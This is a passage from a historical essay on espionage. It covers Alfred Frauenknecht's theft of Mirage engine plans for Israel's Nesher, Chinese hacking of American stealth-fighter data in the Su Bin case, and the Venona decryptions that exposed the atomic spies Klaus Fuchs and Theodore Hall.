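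Ace's papers may have been more valuable for aircraft other than the Tu-144. They also covered the L-1011, a large subsonic airliner much closer to what Aeroflot needed. No public evidence connects the papers to the Il-86, but they arrived at a more useful time for that aircraft than for the supersonic Tu-144, whose prototype had already flown.

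## What Israel gained from complete production plans for the Mirage

Israel had flown the French Mirage III fighter since 1962, and its mechanics already knew how to maintain the engine when a Swiss engineer began selling Israel the plans for making it. The Soviet engineers who received Concorde papers, by contrast, never had a Concorde to take apart.

Israel had also helped shape the next version of the aircraft. The Mirage III carried radar and electronics for bad weather, which is rare in the Middle East, so Israel asked the manufacturer, Dassault, for a simpler fighter with more room for fuel and bombs. Dassault responded with the Mirage 5, which first flew on 19 May 1967. Israel ordered and paid for 50. In June 1967, the month of the Six-Day War, President Charles de Gaulle imposed an arms embargo and France kept the aircraft. France tightened the embargo in January 1969, after Israeli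 commandos raided Beirut airport, and stopped supporting the Mirages that Israel already had. Israel therefore needed spare parts as well as new fighters to replace the more than 60 aircraft it lost in the 1967 war and the fighting that followed.

### The crates from Winterthur

Alfred Frauenknecht headed a technical department at Sulzer, the Winterthur company that made the Mirage's Atar engine for the Swiss air force. Sulzer built it under licence, using plans from the engine's French designer, SNECMA. The Swiss attorney general, quoted by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, said that Frauenknecht had stolen detailed plans, models and tooling instructions for making the engine, and that Israel began receiving them in the autumn of 1968. He allegedly sent 20 crates across the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Swiss arrested him on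 23 September 1969 and then expelled the Israeli military attaché.

Frauenknecht confessed. *Mirage Plans* (1971), a Reuters report on his trial published in The Press, described the haul as about 200,000 secret documents weighing more than two tons. That is about 10 grams per document, the weight of two sheets of office paper, so the count probably refers to individual pages and drawings.

News reports of the payment differ by a factor of ten. *The Press* gave it as 85,000 Swiss francs, or about $18,000, while the Jewish Telegraphic Agency gave 860,000 francs, or $200,000. The larger figure is more likely, because the attorney general had used it since 1969 and Frauenknecht's lawyer said $200,000 had been confiscated. That is a thousandth of the $200 million Israel had reportedly paid for the 50 undelivered fighters.

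In April 1971 the court sentenced Frauenknecht to four and a half years at hard labour. The judges accepted that he had not acted out of greed, though they thought he had been interested in becoming rich. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel*, he said he felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people after the 1967 war.

The two sides at the trial disagreed about how much harm the theft had done. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Prosecutor Demands 7 Year Prison Term for Frauenkhecht* reports the prosecutor's prediction that Switzerland would have great difficulty obtaining modern weapons or licences to build aircraft. A defence lawyer replied that many other countries that owned Mirages or built them under licence had the same information. If so, the plans were not very secret, but they could still be valuable to a country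 that France refused to supply.

### The Nesher

Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), the state aircraft company, secretly built its own version of the Mirage 5, called the Nesher (vulture). According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *IAF Aircraft Inventory*, the Nesher first flew on 21 March 1971, about two and a half years after Frauenknecht's first deliveries, and the air force received its first one that May. Some histories put the first flight in September 1969. If they are right, IAI can hardly have built that aircraft from the stolen plans, since it would have had only a year to make both a fighter and its engine.

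IAI delivered 51 single-seat and 10 two-seat Neshers before production ended in 1974. The aircraft's handling in air combat disappointed pilots at first, but it did well in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. The Jewish Virtual Library credits one squadron with 59 victories for four losses. MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), an article by a company that sells flights in military jets, reports that Nesher pilots claimed over a hundred victories in all. These figures come from the winning side and partly reflect its pilots' skill, but they show that the aircraft worked.

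### Why the Kfir had an American engine

Although the stolen plans were mainly for the Atar, IAI powered its next fighter, the Kfir, with the American General Electric J79. Israel had begun receiving American F-4 Phantoms in 1969, along with a licence to build their J79 engines. The J79 gave nearly a third more thrust than the Atar, and using it in both the Kfir and the Phantom simplified maintenance. By the Jewish Virtual Library's dates, a Mirage trainer fitted with a J79 flew in September 1970, so Israeli engineers were testing a replacement for the Atar six months before the first Nesher flew.

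Israel had good reason to switch engines even if its copies of the Atar worked perfectly, because it could legally get a better engine with the manufacturer's support. The switch therefore does not prove that Israel had failed to copy the Atar. FAS, an American research group, describes the Nesher's engine as an unlicensed Atar, which implies that someone made it without French permission.

Engineers had to change the Mirage design to fit the J79. They shortened and widened the rear fuselage, enlarged the air intakes, added another inlet to cool the afterburner and wrapped the engine in a titanium heatshield. The prototype flew in June 1973, the Kfir entered service in 1975, and IAI built about 220. A later version had small forward wings that made it more agile. The Kfir saw little combat with Israel, with one air victory, in 1979, because American F-15s soon took over as Israel's main air-superiority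 fighters. The US Navy and Marine Corps leased 25 to play the enemy in training.

The Kfir's American engine, the J79, also gave the United States a veto over exports. The Carter administration twice blocked a sale of 24 Kfirs to Ecuador worth about $150 million. In 1977 IAI's president was still waiting for an American answer on a list of possible customers, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Displaying Its Aircraft and Advanced Weapons Technology at Paris Air Show* (1977). Argentina wanted Kfirs too, but the United States would not allow the sale of J79s to South America. Argentina bought 39 used Neshers instead, whose French-designed engine did not give the United States the same veto. It renamed them Daggers and lost eleven in the Falklands War of 1982.

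### Three accounts of where the Nesher came from

Frauenknecht's confession leaves little doubt that Israel obtained engine plans from him. How Israel got the rest of the aircraft is disputed, as is whether it needed his plans to build the Nesher at all. MiGFlug describes three accounts that historians have never reconciled.

The official Israeli account is that Israel already had a complete set of Mirage drawings before the embargo. This is plausible, because Dassault had designed the Mirage 5 for Israel. David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, has said that Israeli engineers worked closely with the French on the Mirage's ground-attack features, but they could have done so without receiving every drawing. "Before the embargo" is also ambiguous, since Frauenknecht's first deliveries came after the embargo of June 1967 but before the stricter one of January 1969. Israel also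 had an interest in denying that it had stolen anything.

The evidence that Frauenknecht stole engine plans is excellent, but the evidence that he also took airframe plans is weak. The best-known account treats the Swiss plans as decisive, and the ANU Museum in Israel says his documents included full plans for producing a Mirage 5. However, Sulzer made engines, and the Swiss air force flew the Mirage III, not the Mirage 5. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report of the verdict mentions material documenting the manufacture of the Mirage III-C, but the attorney general had described only engine plans. 19FortyFive, a defence website, relays a claim that Frauenknecht could not have supplied the Mirage 5's airframe plans and that his story was partly a cover for a secret deal.

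In the third account, that deal was with Dassault. The aviation writers Doug Dildy and Pablo Calcaterra claim that Dassault quietly supplied airframe parts and jigs, the frames that hold parts in place during assembly, through a licensing arrangement made in January 1968 with the help of the American company North American Rockwell. They say the first bare airframes came from France.

*Mirages I*, a discussion on an aviation forum, cites as further evidence a French maker's plate on a Nesher displayed in Israel. It also cites an interview with Gene Salvay, an American aircraft designer whom Rockwell sent to Israel in 1970 to help fit the J79. Salvay reportedly saw American technicians assembling French-made Mirage 5s at IAI. Some contributors also argue that IAI could not have learned to make a supersonic fighter so quickly, because its only comparable experience was building a simple jet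 trainer under licence.

This evidence doesn't settle how many aircraft came from France. According to the forum discussion, IAI admits to receiving one kit, which would explain the plate, and Salvay's story is second-hand. IAI's inexperience shows only that the company probably had some help. Station Haxo, a French website, treats the most elaborate version, in which American cargo planes flew all the parts to Israel, as a persistent rumour. But the lack of French documents is weak evidence against a deal, because France was selling Mirages to Arab countries and had good reason to hide a deal with Israel.

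A mixture of the accounts fits the evidence better than any single one. The Jewish Virtual Library says Israel got the airframe plans privately from Dassault and the engine plans by espionage. In *Israel's "Young Lion"*, Michel, a US Air Force historian, similarly credits both Dassault and an underground network of sympathisers. This would explain why Israel went to so much trouble over the engine. Dassault could quietly share its own drawings, but the Atar engine belonged to SNECMA, a French state-owned company. It leaves open how much finished hardware Dassault also supplied.

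### What the theft was worth

The value of Frauenknecht's plans depends on what Israel could get elsewhere.

| Account | Source of the airframe | What the stolen plans added |
|---|---|---|
| Israel already had the drawings | Work with Dassault before the embargo | The ability to make engines and spare parts |
| The Swiss plans were decisive | Frauenknecht's crates | Most of what Israel needed to build the aircraft |
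| Dassault supplied parts and tooling | France, with American help | Perhaps only spare parts for engines |

If Israel had the airframe drawings but could get new Atars only by making them from the stolen plans, then without the theft an Israeli-built Mirage would have had to wait for the J79. The Kfir entered service about four years after the Nesher, so in that case the theft saved at most about four years. The actual saving would have been smaller, because IAI would presumably have hurried the J79 version with no other engine available. But even a delay of two and a half years would have left Israel without Neshers in the war of October 1973.

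The theft also saved less time if Israel simply wanted more modern fighters, since Phantoms had been arriving since 1969. If Dassault or another European company supplied finished Atars, the theft saved no time on the Nesher. Even then, the plans may have helped Israel make parts for the Mirages it already flew. With tooling instructions for a single turbine part, a factory could keep existing engines running long before it could build a whole new one. No public record shows whether Israel used the plans this way, but it needed spare parts as soon as French support stopped.

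### Production plans and an experienced user

Frauenknecht's tooling instructions covered factory methods that design drawings often leave out. They were especially suitable for copying because they came from a licensee. Sulzer had not designed the Atar, so SNECMA had to give it enough information to make the engine. SNECMA's own papers might have left out knowledge that everyone there already had.

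Even a licensee's files may not be enough for a beginner. Sulzer had spent eight years studying jet engines of its own before it took on licensed work, and it could presumably ask SNECMA when something was unclear. Israel could not openly do that, but it had Atar engines in its own aircraft. Its engineers could measure a real part when a drawing was unclear and compare a copied part with one that worked. Many of the people who could understand and use the files were therefore already maintaining the air force's Mirages.

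Israel, Frauenknecht's former customer, had unusually deep experience using the Mirage. In 1979 and 1980 Israeli instructors trained Swiss air force pilots on the aircraft, whose engines Sulzer had built for Switzerland. The Swiss Defence Ministry said it had chosen the Israelis for their long experience with the Mirage, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Furor Over Swiss-Israeli Connection* (1982).

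Flying and repairing an aircraft is different from manufacturing one, and the three accounts lead to opposite conclusions about whether drawings are enough to manufacture one. If IAI built the Nesher from drawings alone, a company that had previously made only a simple trainer produced a supersonic fighter within a few years, which would be strong evidence that drawings can be enough. If Dassault sent jigs, parts and partly finished aircraft, the case supports the opposite view, because even an experienced user with production plans needed the original maker's help.

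Israeli engineers did learn to design fighters that went beyond the Mirage. After the Kfir, IAI began work in 1980 on the Lavi, which resembled the American F-16, and a prototype flew in 1986. The government cancelled the Lavi in 1987 because it cost too much, according to Rashba's *The Lion That Never Roared*. Nobody has shown how much of the engineers' ability came from stolen plans and how much from years of legitimate work with French and American companies.

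The Mirage III had also been in service for about seven years when Frauenknecht began his deliveries, and a second company had already made its engine from the same plans. By contrast, the files of an unfinished engine may contain no tooling instructions, because nobody has yet built the factory.

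## American stealth fighter data and China's J-20 and FC-31

Unlike the Israelis with the Mirage, Chinese engineers had no F-22 or F-35 to compare with the files they received. Outsiders also know much less about how the engineers used those files. A businessman admitted part of the theft in an American court. Leaked documents and officials' statements describe larger thefts but give few details. The claim that the files shaped two Chinese stealth fighters, the J-20 and the FC-31, rests mainly on how the aircraft look.

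### What Su Bin admitted

Su Bin was a Chinese citizen living in Canada who owned Lode-Tech, a small company that dealt mainly in aircraft cable harnesses. Canadian police arrested him in June 2014. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China to break into American companies' computers and illegally export military data. The conspiracy ran from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*. That July a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $10,000, the department announced.

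The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* says the conspiracy ended in May 2014 and describes how the three men worked. Su emailed the names of people to target. One of the hackers broke into the companies' networks and sent back lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the useful ones in yellow, the hacker copied them, and Su translated some of the results. Su was trained in aviation, so he could pick out valuable files by name. From one list of 1,467 pages, he chose 146 files and folders on the C-17, a Boeing military transport aircraft.

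The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* identifies the other two men as Chinese military officers and says the group addressed reports to a department of the Chinese general staff. Whether anyone had ordered the thefts is less clear. In March 2016, Segal wrote in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that the emails made the hackers sound like freelancers advertising their services. A design bureau that had asked for particular files, as Soviet designers did, would have been more likely to use them than one that was offered files it hadn't requested.

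The best-documented theft of stealth fighter data was mostly a theft of data on the C-17, a cargo aircraft that had been in service since the 1990s. The facts that Su admitted include no total for the files stolen, and the figures that news reports usually give are the hackers' own claims. According to The Register's *FBI* (2014), the hackers boasted of taking 630,000 files on the C-17, or 65 gigabytes, and investigators believed that another 220 megabytes concerned the F-22. By those figures, the F-22 material was about a third of one percent the size of the C-17 material. One of the hackers elsewhere gave the number of C-17 files as 85,000. Sciutto (2019) writes in *The Shadow War* that the group also took tens of thousands of files on the F-22 and F-35.

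### Two documents about the fighters

Prosecutors argued that Su should get a longer sentence because he had stolen trade secrets for a foreign government. To support this, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) includes sworn statements from the engineers who wrote two of the stolen documents.

One document was a training presentation about the launcher that pushes missiles out of the F-22's internal weapons bay. Carrying missiles inside the aircraft helps hide it from radar. Nicolas DeSimini finished the presentation in March 2004, 21 months before the F-22 entered service, and a hacker sent Su photographs of it in April 2010. DeSimini swore that a reader could use the diagrams and descriptions to reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. The presentation was over 140 pages long, but the FBI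 showed him only five images, so it is unclear how much of it Su had.

The other document was a flight test plan for the F-35. John Korstian and his colleagues at Lockheed Martin completed the plan in August 2001, while they were still designing the aircraft. It set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours to fly them, which instruments to fit and how to measure their limits. Su sent a partly translated version to one of the hackers in May 2012. That version contained pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist in 2001, so the thieves had probably obtained a later edition.

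China had begun flying the J-20 the year before, and the stolen test plan could have shown its engineers what to measure and in what order, though they could not have used it to manufacture parts. The plan took 59,959 hours of work, or about 30 person-years. Stealing it would have saved China only part of that work, because China still had to write a plan for its own aircraft.

### What the thieves said the files were worth

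The hackers and Su made much larger claims in their emails, writing that F-35 test plans and "blueprints" would let China catch up rapidly with American levels and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders" (Defense News, 2016). But Su was trying to sell the material, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. He expected "big money" for the C-17 data and complained that a Chinese company was "too stingy" for paying $5,000. The low price may mean that the buyer did not expect the files to save years of work, or only that it knew Su had few other customers.

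Prosecutors estimated the American loss at between $1.5 million and $1.9 million, the cost of writing just seven C-17 technical manuals. An expert for the defence estimated about $742,000. Both figures cover American labour and exclude the fighters, so they don't measure what the thieves gained either.

Kidwell goes further in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. She writes that much of the stolen information was neither classified nor export-controlled, but that together it allowed China to reverse-engineer many aircraft components and save time and money. Kidwell is the historian of the US Air Force's Office of Special Investigations, which helped calculate the loss. Her claim is plausible for a transport aircraft, since Chinese engineers were developing a similar one, the Y-20. But she doesn't name any components or say how many years China saved.

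Su also edited a report about an unidentified military programme that prosecutors called Project A. In a passage quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote that the material "showed us perfectly" how the American navy, air force and army planned to fight together. He was asking for support to obtain more material, so this too was partly a sales pitch. Still, the gain he described was advance warning of American plans rather than a design to copy.

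### The F-35 intrusions and the fifty terabytes

Officials had been describing larger thefts of F-35 data for years before Su's arrest. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft, which could make the jet easier to defend against, according to *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009). Lockheed Martin disputed the story. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* pointed out that the newspaper and the company could both be right if the intruders had taken sensitive but unclassified files.

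In January 2015, Der Spiegel (2015) published more details in slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. According to the slides, the stolen material included the radar's design, engine schematics, methods for cooling exhaust gases and maps of heat on the aircraft's rear deck. Nextgov's *Chinese Cyber Spies Stole Australian and U.S. Fighter Jet Secrets* (2015) dates the main theft to a 2007 break-in at Lockheed Martin.

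The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015) described the stolen F-35 data as top secret. The F-35 programme office replied that the slides showed only unclassified data, according to The Washington Times (2015). The NSA had marked the briefing top secret but its lines about radar and engines unclassified. This fits the programme office's reply, although those marks apply to the NSA's summary and not necessarily to the stolen files.

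The fifty-terabyte figure, which Gilli and Gilli and many others have repeated, comes from a different slide. It is a total for Chinese intrusions into American defence networks and also covers the B-2 bomber, a space-based laser, refuelling schedules and the personal records of 33,000 air force officers. The slide gives no separate figure for the F-35 or the F-22. Contributors to a forum discussion, *Snowden documents reveal the Chinese stole 50 terabytes of F35 data*, suspected that some of the supposed F-35 details belonged to the B-2. Their suspicion is reasonable for the rear deck, because the B-2's exhaust flows over its wing, while the F-35's leaves through a round nozzle at the tail.

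In January 2015 Hong Lei, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the accusations "totally groundless and unproven". Su's guilty plea the next year made that denial harder to believe, but the plea concerned his own group's thefts and did not confirm the 2007 break-in.

American officials publicly described a response aimed more at contractors than at the aircraft. At the 2013 Senate hearing, the Pentagon's Frank Kendall said he would impose stronger consequences on companies that failed to protect design information, according to East Idaho News' *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a ‘Major Problem’* (2013). According to the NSA slides, assessing the damage and rebuilding networks after all the intrusions cost more than $100 million. It is not publicly known whether engineers also redesigned any part of the F-35 because of the thefts. Despite better security,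 hackers later stole defence schematics in Australia. Fortune (2017) reported that Australian officials had not identified the culprit, but that the attack had used a tool popular with Chinese hackers.

### What the shapes show

The J-20 resembles the F-22 from some angles, and the FC-31 and its successor, the J-35, resemble the F-35, though the differences are also easy to see.

| Feature | F-22 | J-20 | F-35 | FC-31 and J-35 |
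|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Two | Two | One | Two |
| Exhaust nozzles | Flat, and able to tilt | Round | Round | Round |
| Horizontal control surfaces | Behind the wing | Ahead of the wing | Behind the wing | Behind the wing |
| Main role | Air combat | Air combat at long range | Ground attack and air combat | Export demonstrator, then naval and air force fighter |
| Vertical landing | No | No | One version | No |

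Much of the likeness between the Chinese and American fighters follows from physics, as it did with Concorde and the Tu-144. Designers who want to hide an aircraft from radar align its edges, tilt its tail fins and carry its weapons inside. The general shape of such an aircraft had been visible in photographs of the F-22 since 1990. The Washington Free Beacon cited "remarkable similarities" between photographs of the F-35 and the J-20, although the two aircraft differ in size, number of engines and the position of their control surfaces. It also reported that American intelligence agencies believed the stolen data had gone into the J-20. The agencies may be right, but if so they presumably had better evidence than the photographs.

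The J-20's forward control surfaces, its most obvious departure from American practice, may also owe something to foreign help, though not to hacking. Chengdu, the J-20's maker, had already used them on an earlier fighter, the J-10. In CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, Lewis noted that the J-10 looked surprisingly like Israel's cancelled Lavi, and that Israeli companies had worked closely with China's defence industry in the 1980s.

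The case for copying is stronger for the FC-31 than for the J-20. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) argues that the FC-31's maker, Shenyang, had mostly built copies of Russian fighters and had shown little ability to design its own. Shenyang therefore probably needed help, but we can't tell from its inexperience where the help came from. AIN credits Su's data, but the only F-35 document that the court filings describe in detail is the test plan, which Su sent five months before the FC-31 first flew. Shenyang must have settled the layout long before then. Files from the 2007 break-in could have arrived early enough to influence it.

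The FC-31's two engines also limited how much Shenyang could copy. China had no single engine as powerful as the F-35's. An aircraft with two smaller engines needs a different rear fuselage, and its air ducts, fuel tanks and weapons bay have to fit around them. Drawings of the F-35's radar or surface treatments could still have been useful, but photographs can't show whether Shenyang used them.

### From the break-ins to service

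The J-20 dates come mainly from The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), and the J-35's flight dates come from Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website.

| Date | Known or reported theft | Chinese aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Hackers enter Lockheed Martin (2007) | J-20 development begins |
| 2008 | Su's conspiracy begins | The air force chooses Chengdu's design |
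| April 2010 | Su receives images of the F-22 launcher presentation | Chengdu is building the J-20 prototype |
| January 2011 | | J-20 first flies |
| May 2012 | Su sends the F-35 test plan | Shenyang is preparing the FC-31 |
| October 2012 | | FC-31 first flies |
| 2017 | | J-20 enters service |
| October 2021 | | Naval J-35 first flies |
| September 2023 | | J-35A, the land-based version, first flies |
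| About 2025 | | J-35 enters service |

The 2007 break-in came early enough to affect the J-20's detailed design, but probably not the decision to build a stealth fighter. Su's material arrived after the J-20's shape was fixed. It could have influenced components or the flight tests, which lasted until 2017 and led to several changes in later prototypes.

These dates also affect Gilli and Gilli's argument that imitation saved China little time, because they counted about twenty years of development for the J-20. If development began only in 2006 or 2007, it took ten or eleven years, compared with nineteen for the F-22 from the start of its demonstration phase. But these starting points are not equivalent, because Chinese researchers had presumably been studying stealth for years before 2006. Depending on the start date chosen, China saved either almost no time or eight to nine years, and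 neither estimate isolates the effect of the stolen files.

The FC-31 took much longer to enter service, mainly because it lacked a military buyer rather than because of engineering problems. According to *Shenyang J-35* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Shenyang had lost the air force's competition to Chengdu and funded its own project privately, hoping for foreign customers. The armed forces took no formal interest until about 2018. If stolen files cut two years from the design work, Shenyang would have had a demonstrator sooner but still no order. The theft may therefore have done little to speed the FC-31's entry into service, even though it is the Chinese fighter that observers most often link to F-35 data.

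### The J-35 and Chinese engines in 2026

The J-35 is now more than a demonstrator. Janes reported that the air force flew the J-35A and the navy flew the J-35 over the Beijing parade of September 2025. The carrier *Fujian* had already launched and recovered J-35s with electromagnetic equipment, according to the Fujian provincial government (2025). No other country had launched a stealth fighter from a carrier this way, so China could not have copied the whole achievement. Military Machine counted at least 57 J-35s by early 2026. In May, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026) covered the unveiling of a new variant, the J-35AE, and its possible appeal to foreign buyers.

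It is unclear how good the aircraft is. MiGFlug's *Shenyang FC-31 / J-35* says that almost every specification is an estimate based on photographs, satellite images and state media. Even respectable sources contain obvious errors. Mitchell Institute's *J-35 Technical Data* lists an empty weight of 2,646 pounds, which is about the weight of a small car.

The engines have improved, but later than the airframes, and the J-20 and J-35 both entered service before their intended engines were ready. The J-20 first used Russian AL-31 engines and then the Chinese WS-10. Its intended engine, the WS-15, was still in flight tests in March 2023, six years after the aircraft entered service. China does not publish how many J-20s have received it since. The FC-31 first flew with Russian engines, while the J-35 uses two Chinese WS-21s. The Mitchell Institute says the more advanced WS-19 will replace them.

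China had tried hard to steal engine technology. Matt McInnis, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Fox News that Chinese espionage had concentrated on jet engines "almost more than anything else". American prosecutors won a conviction against a Chinese spy who had recruited experts from GE Aviation and other companies since at least 2013. The slow progress supports the view that knowledge of an engine does not give a country the ability to make one. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because no public source shows that China obtained a complete set of engine drawings. The NSA's list mentions engine schematics, but the details under that heading concern heat and cooling, which matter for hiding an aircraft from sensors, and do not include instructions for casting or machining turbine blades.

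### Whether later progress refutes the 2019 argument

In 2011, Saunders and Wiseman judged China's military aviation industry to be 15 to 20 years behind, and expected problems with engines, electronics and integrating the systems to delay the J-20 until about 2020. The J-20 entered service three years earlier than that, partly because China accepted a less capable aircraft with an interim engine. Anonymous Chinese sources quoted by Gilli and Gilli said China put it into service before it was ready because of tension in the South China Sea.

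In 2023 McInnis estimated that espionage and Russian help had together cut China's gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. The dates of entry into service show a similar gap. The J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, and the J-35 about ten years after the first F-35s became operational in 2015. China has evidently gained ground, but the dates don't rule out that its fighters are much worse than the American ones.

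This progress shows that copying need not leave a country permanently stuck with inferior aircraft. Gilli and Gilli did not claim otherwise, and China has spent decades and a great deal of money building the advanced industry that they say a copier needs. Its airframes were ready before its engines, as their argument implies, and the J-35 entered service thirteen years after its demonstrator first flew.

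The same events are also consistent with a large gain from theft. James Anderson, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon, told Fox News that espionage had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be". He could be right even if China needed all the money it invested, because stolen test results are most useful to engineers who are already running tests. American military officers who spoke to Sciutto dismissed the FC-31 and the Y-20 as poor copies. Bob Anderson, the FBI's former head of counterintelligence, had seen the intelligence and called the loss of F-35 data "a huge problem". Neither he nor the officers said how many years the theft saved China.

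China's progress most likely came from two decades of heavy investment, with theft as one contribution among several. China also had Russian fighters to study, Israeli help, joint ventures with Western manufacturers and, probably, wreckage of the F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. Lewis wrote in 2011 that there was not enough data to say whether any stolen American technology had gone into the J-20. Su's case later proved that some F-22 and F-35 files reached Chinese officers, but there is still no proof that the files went from those officers to the design bureaus.

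Any gain in countering American fighters is even harder to see. Data on the F-35's radar and heat could help China build better sensors and jammers, regardless of how good Chinese engines are. The United States kept the effects of Tolkachev's material secret for decades, and China has the same reasons to keep any gain secret.

### What evidence would settle it

Dated records from Chengdu and Shenyang would be the most useful for judging how much the stolen data helped. If the J-20's designers changed a radar or weapons bay within months of receiving a file, and cited the file, the theft would clearly have contributed, but not if they had settled the design a year before. Evaluations by the engineers who used the material, like those that Soviet ministries wrote, would be better evidence than the hackers' reports.

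If theft mattered a great deal, the components whose files China obtained should have improved faster than equally difficult ones whose files it never had. Checking this requires a list of the stolen files. American investigators may have a partial list, but they have not published one.

The aircraft could also provide evidence of copying. A shared outline proves little, but two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose the same arbitrary dimensions inside a missile launcher or to repeat a mistake that Lockheed Martin later corrected. Checking for such matches requires access to the hardware. China has not exported the J-20, but if it sells the J-35AE abroad, foreign engineers will be able to look inside one.

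## How soon thieves used the designs and how late victims noticed

The table shows both lags for each theft. A first test or first flight counts as a working product. Discovery means the victim had identified the thief or, for the F-35, knew about the break-in.

| Theft | First known loss | Exploitation lag | Discovery lag | Noticed before a working product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Fuchs) | 1942 | About 4 years from the bomb design of 1945 | About 7 years | At about the same time |
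| Atomic bomb (Hall) | Late 1944 | Under 5 years | About 5 years | Probably not |
| Atomic bomb (Seborer) | 1944–1946 | Unknown | About 10 years | No |
| Hydrogen bomb papers (Fuchs) | March 1948 | Over 7 years, if the two-stage bomb drew on them | Under 2 years | Yes, in part |
| Concorde (Pavlov) | By February 1965 | No product traced | Caught with drawings | Yes |
| Concorde (Ace) | 1967 or later | No product traced | Up to 25 years | No |
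| Mirage engine (Frauenknecht) | Autumn 1968 | About 2½ years, if the Nesher used the plans | About 1 year | Yes |
| F-35 (2007 break-in) | 2007 | None proven; the FC-31 flew after 5 years | At most 2 years | Yes |
| F-22 and F-35 (Su Bin) | 2008 or later | None proven | Under 6 years | No, if the J-20 or FC-31 drew on the files |

Detecting the theft early did not stop the thieves from building aircraft, and in each case they kept whatever they had already received. The Swiss arrested Frauenknecht eighteen months before the Nesher flew, and the French caught Pavlov almost four years before the Tu-144 flew. Newspapers reported the F-35 break-in more than three years before the FC-31's first flight.

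The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, before the United States understood most of the theft behind it. A memo by the American codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), dates the identification of Fuchs to August 1949, while *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a collection of declassified documents, puts it in September. Investigators did not reach his courier and the other members of the network until 1950.

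### What the FBI knew during the war

American investigators had evidence of atomic spying long before they heard of Fuchs. In spring 1943 the FBI was watching Steve Nelson, a Communist official in California. According to Benson and Warner, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover allegedly learned from this surveillance that the Manhattan Project existed. In 1944 agents secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that they found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, one of the project's main sites. Adams then evaded the agents and left the country.

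In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The United States therefore knew four years before the Soviet test that it had lost atomic secrets, but not how much it had lost or who most of the spies were. Fuchs kept supplying information from Britain. In his confession, published in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he last handed over information in February or March 1949.

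If any evidence of a loss counted as discovery, the discovery lag for the atomic bomb would be about three years, from the first British reports in 1941 to the search in 1944. The lag for Fuchs himself was about seven years, which is the more useful figure because knowing that some spy existed did not let anyone stop him.

### How codebreakers found Fuchs and Hall

Investigators identified Fuchs through Venona, an American project to read Soviet telegrams. Soviet clerks turned each word into a number from a codebook, then hid the number by adding random digits from a printed pad, using each page only once. This system is secure if no two messages share a page. But in early 1942, for unknown reasons, a Soviet printing centre produced duplicates of more than 35,000 pages.

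An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose one clerk encodes a word as 4821 and adds the random digits 7395, without carrying between columns, to get 1116. Another clerk encodes a different word as 3057 and adds the same random digits to get 0342. An analyst who subtracts the second result from the first, also column by column, gets 1874. Subtracting 3057 from 4821 in the same way also gives 1874, because the subtraction cancels the random digits.

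Analysts then had to work out which words the remaining numbers stood for. They found signs of the duplicates in autumn 1943 and broke into the KGB's system in November 1944, but needed almost two more years to read any of its messages. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read one that listed leading scientists on the bomb project, according to *Venona Story*, a history by the NSA, which later took over the work.

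The Soviet telegrams that exposed Fuchs dated from June to November 1944, and one of them quoted a paper he had written. The US Army collected Soviet telegrams throughout the war, so most of the delay in identifying him came from decrypting them.

When codebreaking identified a spy, prosecutors could not use it as evidence in court, because both governments wanted to keep it secret. According to The National Archives, Fuchs was convicted solely on his confession, and the investigation itself produced no evidence of his spying. If he had said nothing, Britain might have had to leave him free.

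A telegram of November 1944 gave Theodore Hall's real name and described a report he had handed over on Los Alamos. Gardner translated it in 1949 or 1950. Bunk's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* says Hoover began pursuing Hall in April 1950. That August, AFSA noted that the FBI could not yet arrest him because the telegrams were the only evidence against him. Agents questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

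The public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, when the United States released the decrypted telegrams. Hall, then 70 and living in Cambridge, England, refused to confirm or deny the accusation, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*. Russian intelligence had tried to protect him. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs describing a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whose details did not fit Hall. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus never existed.

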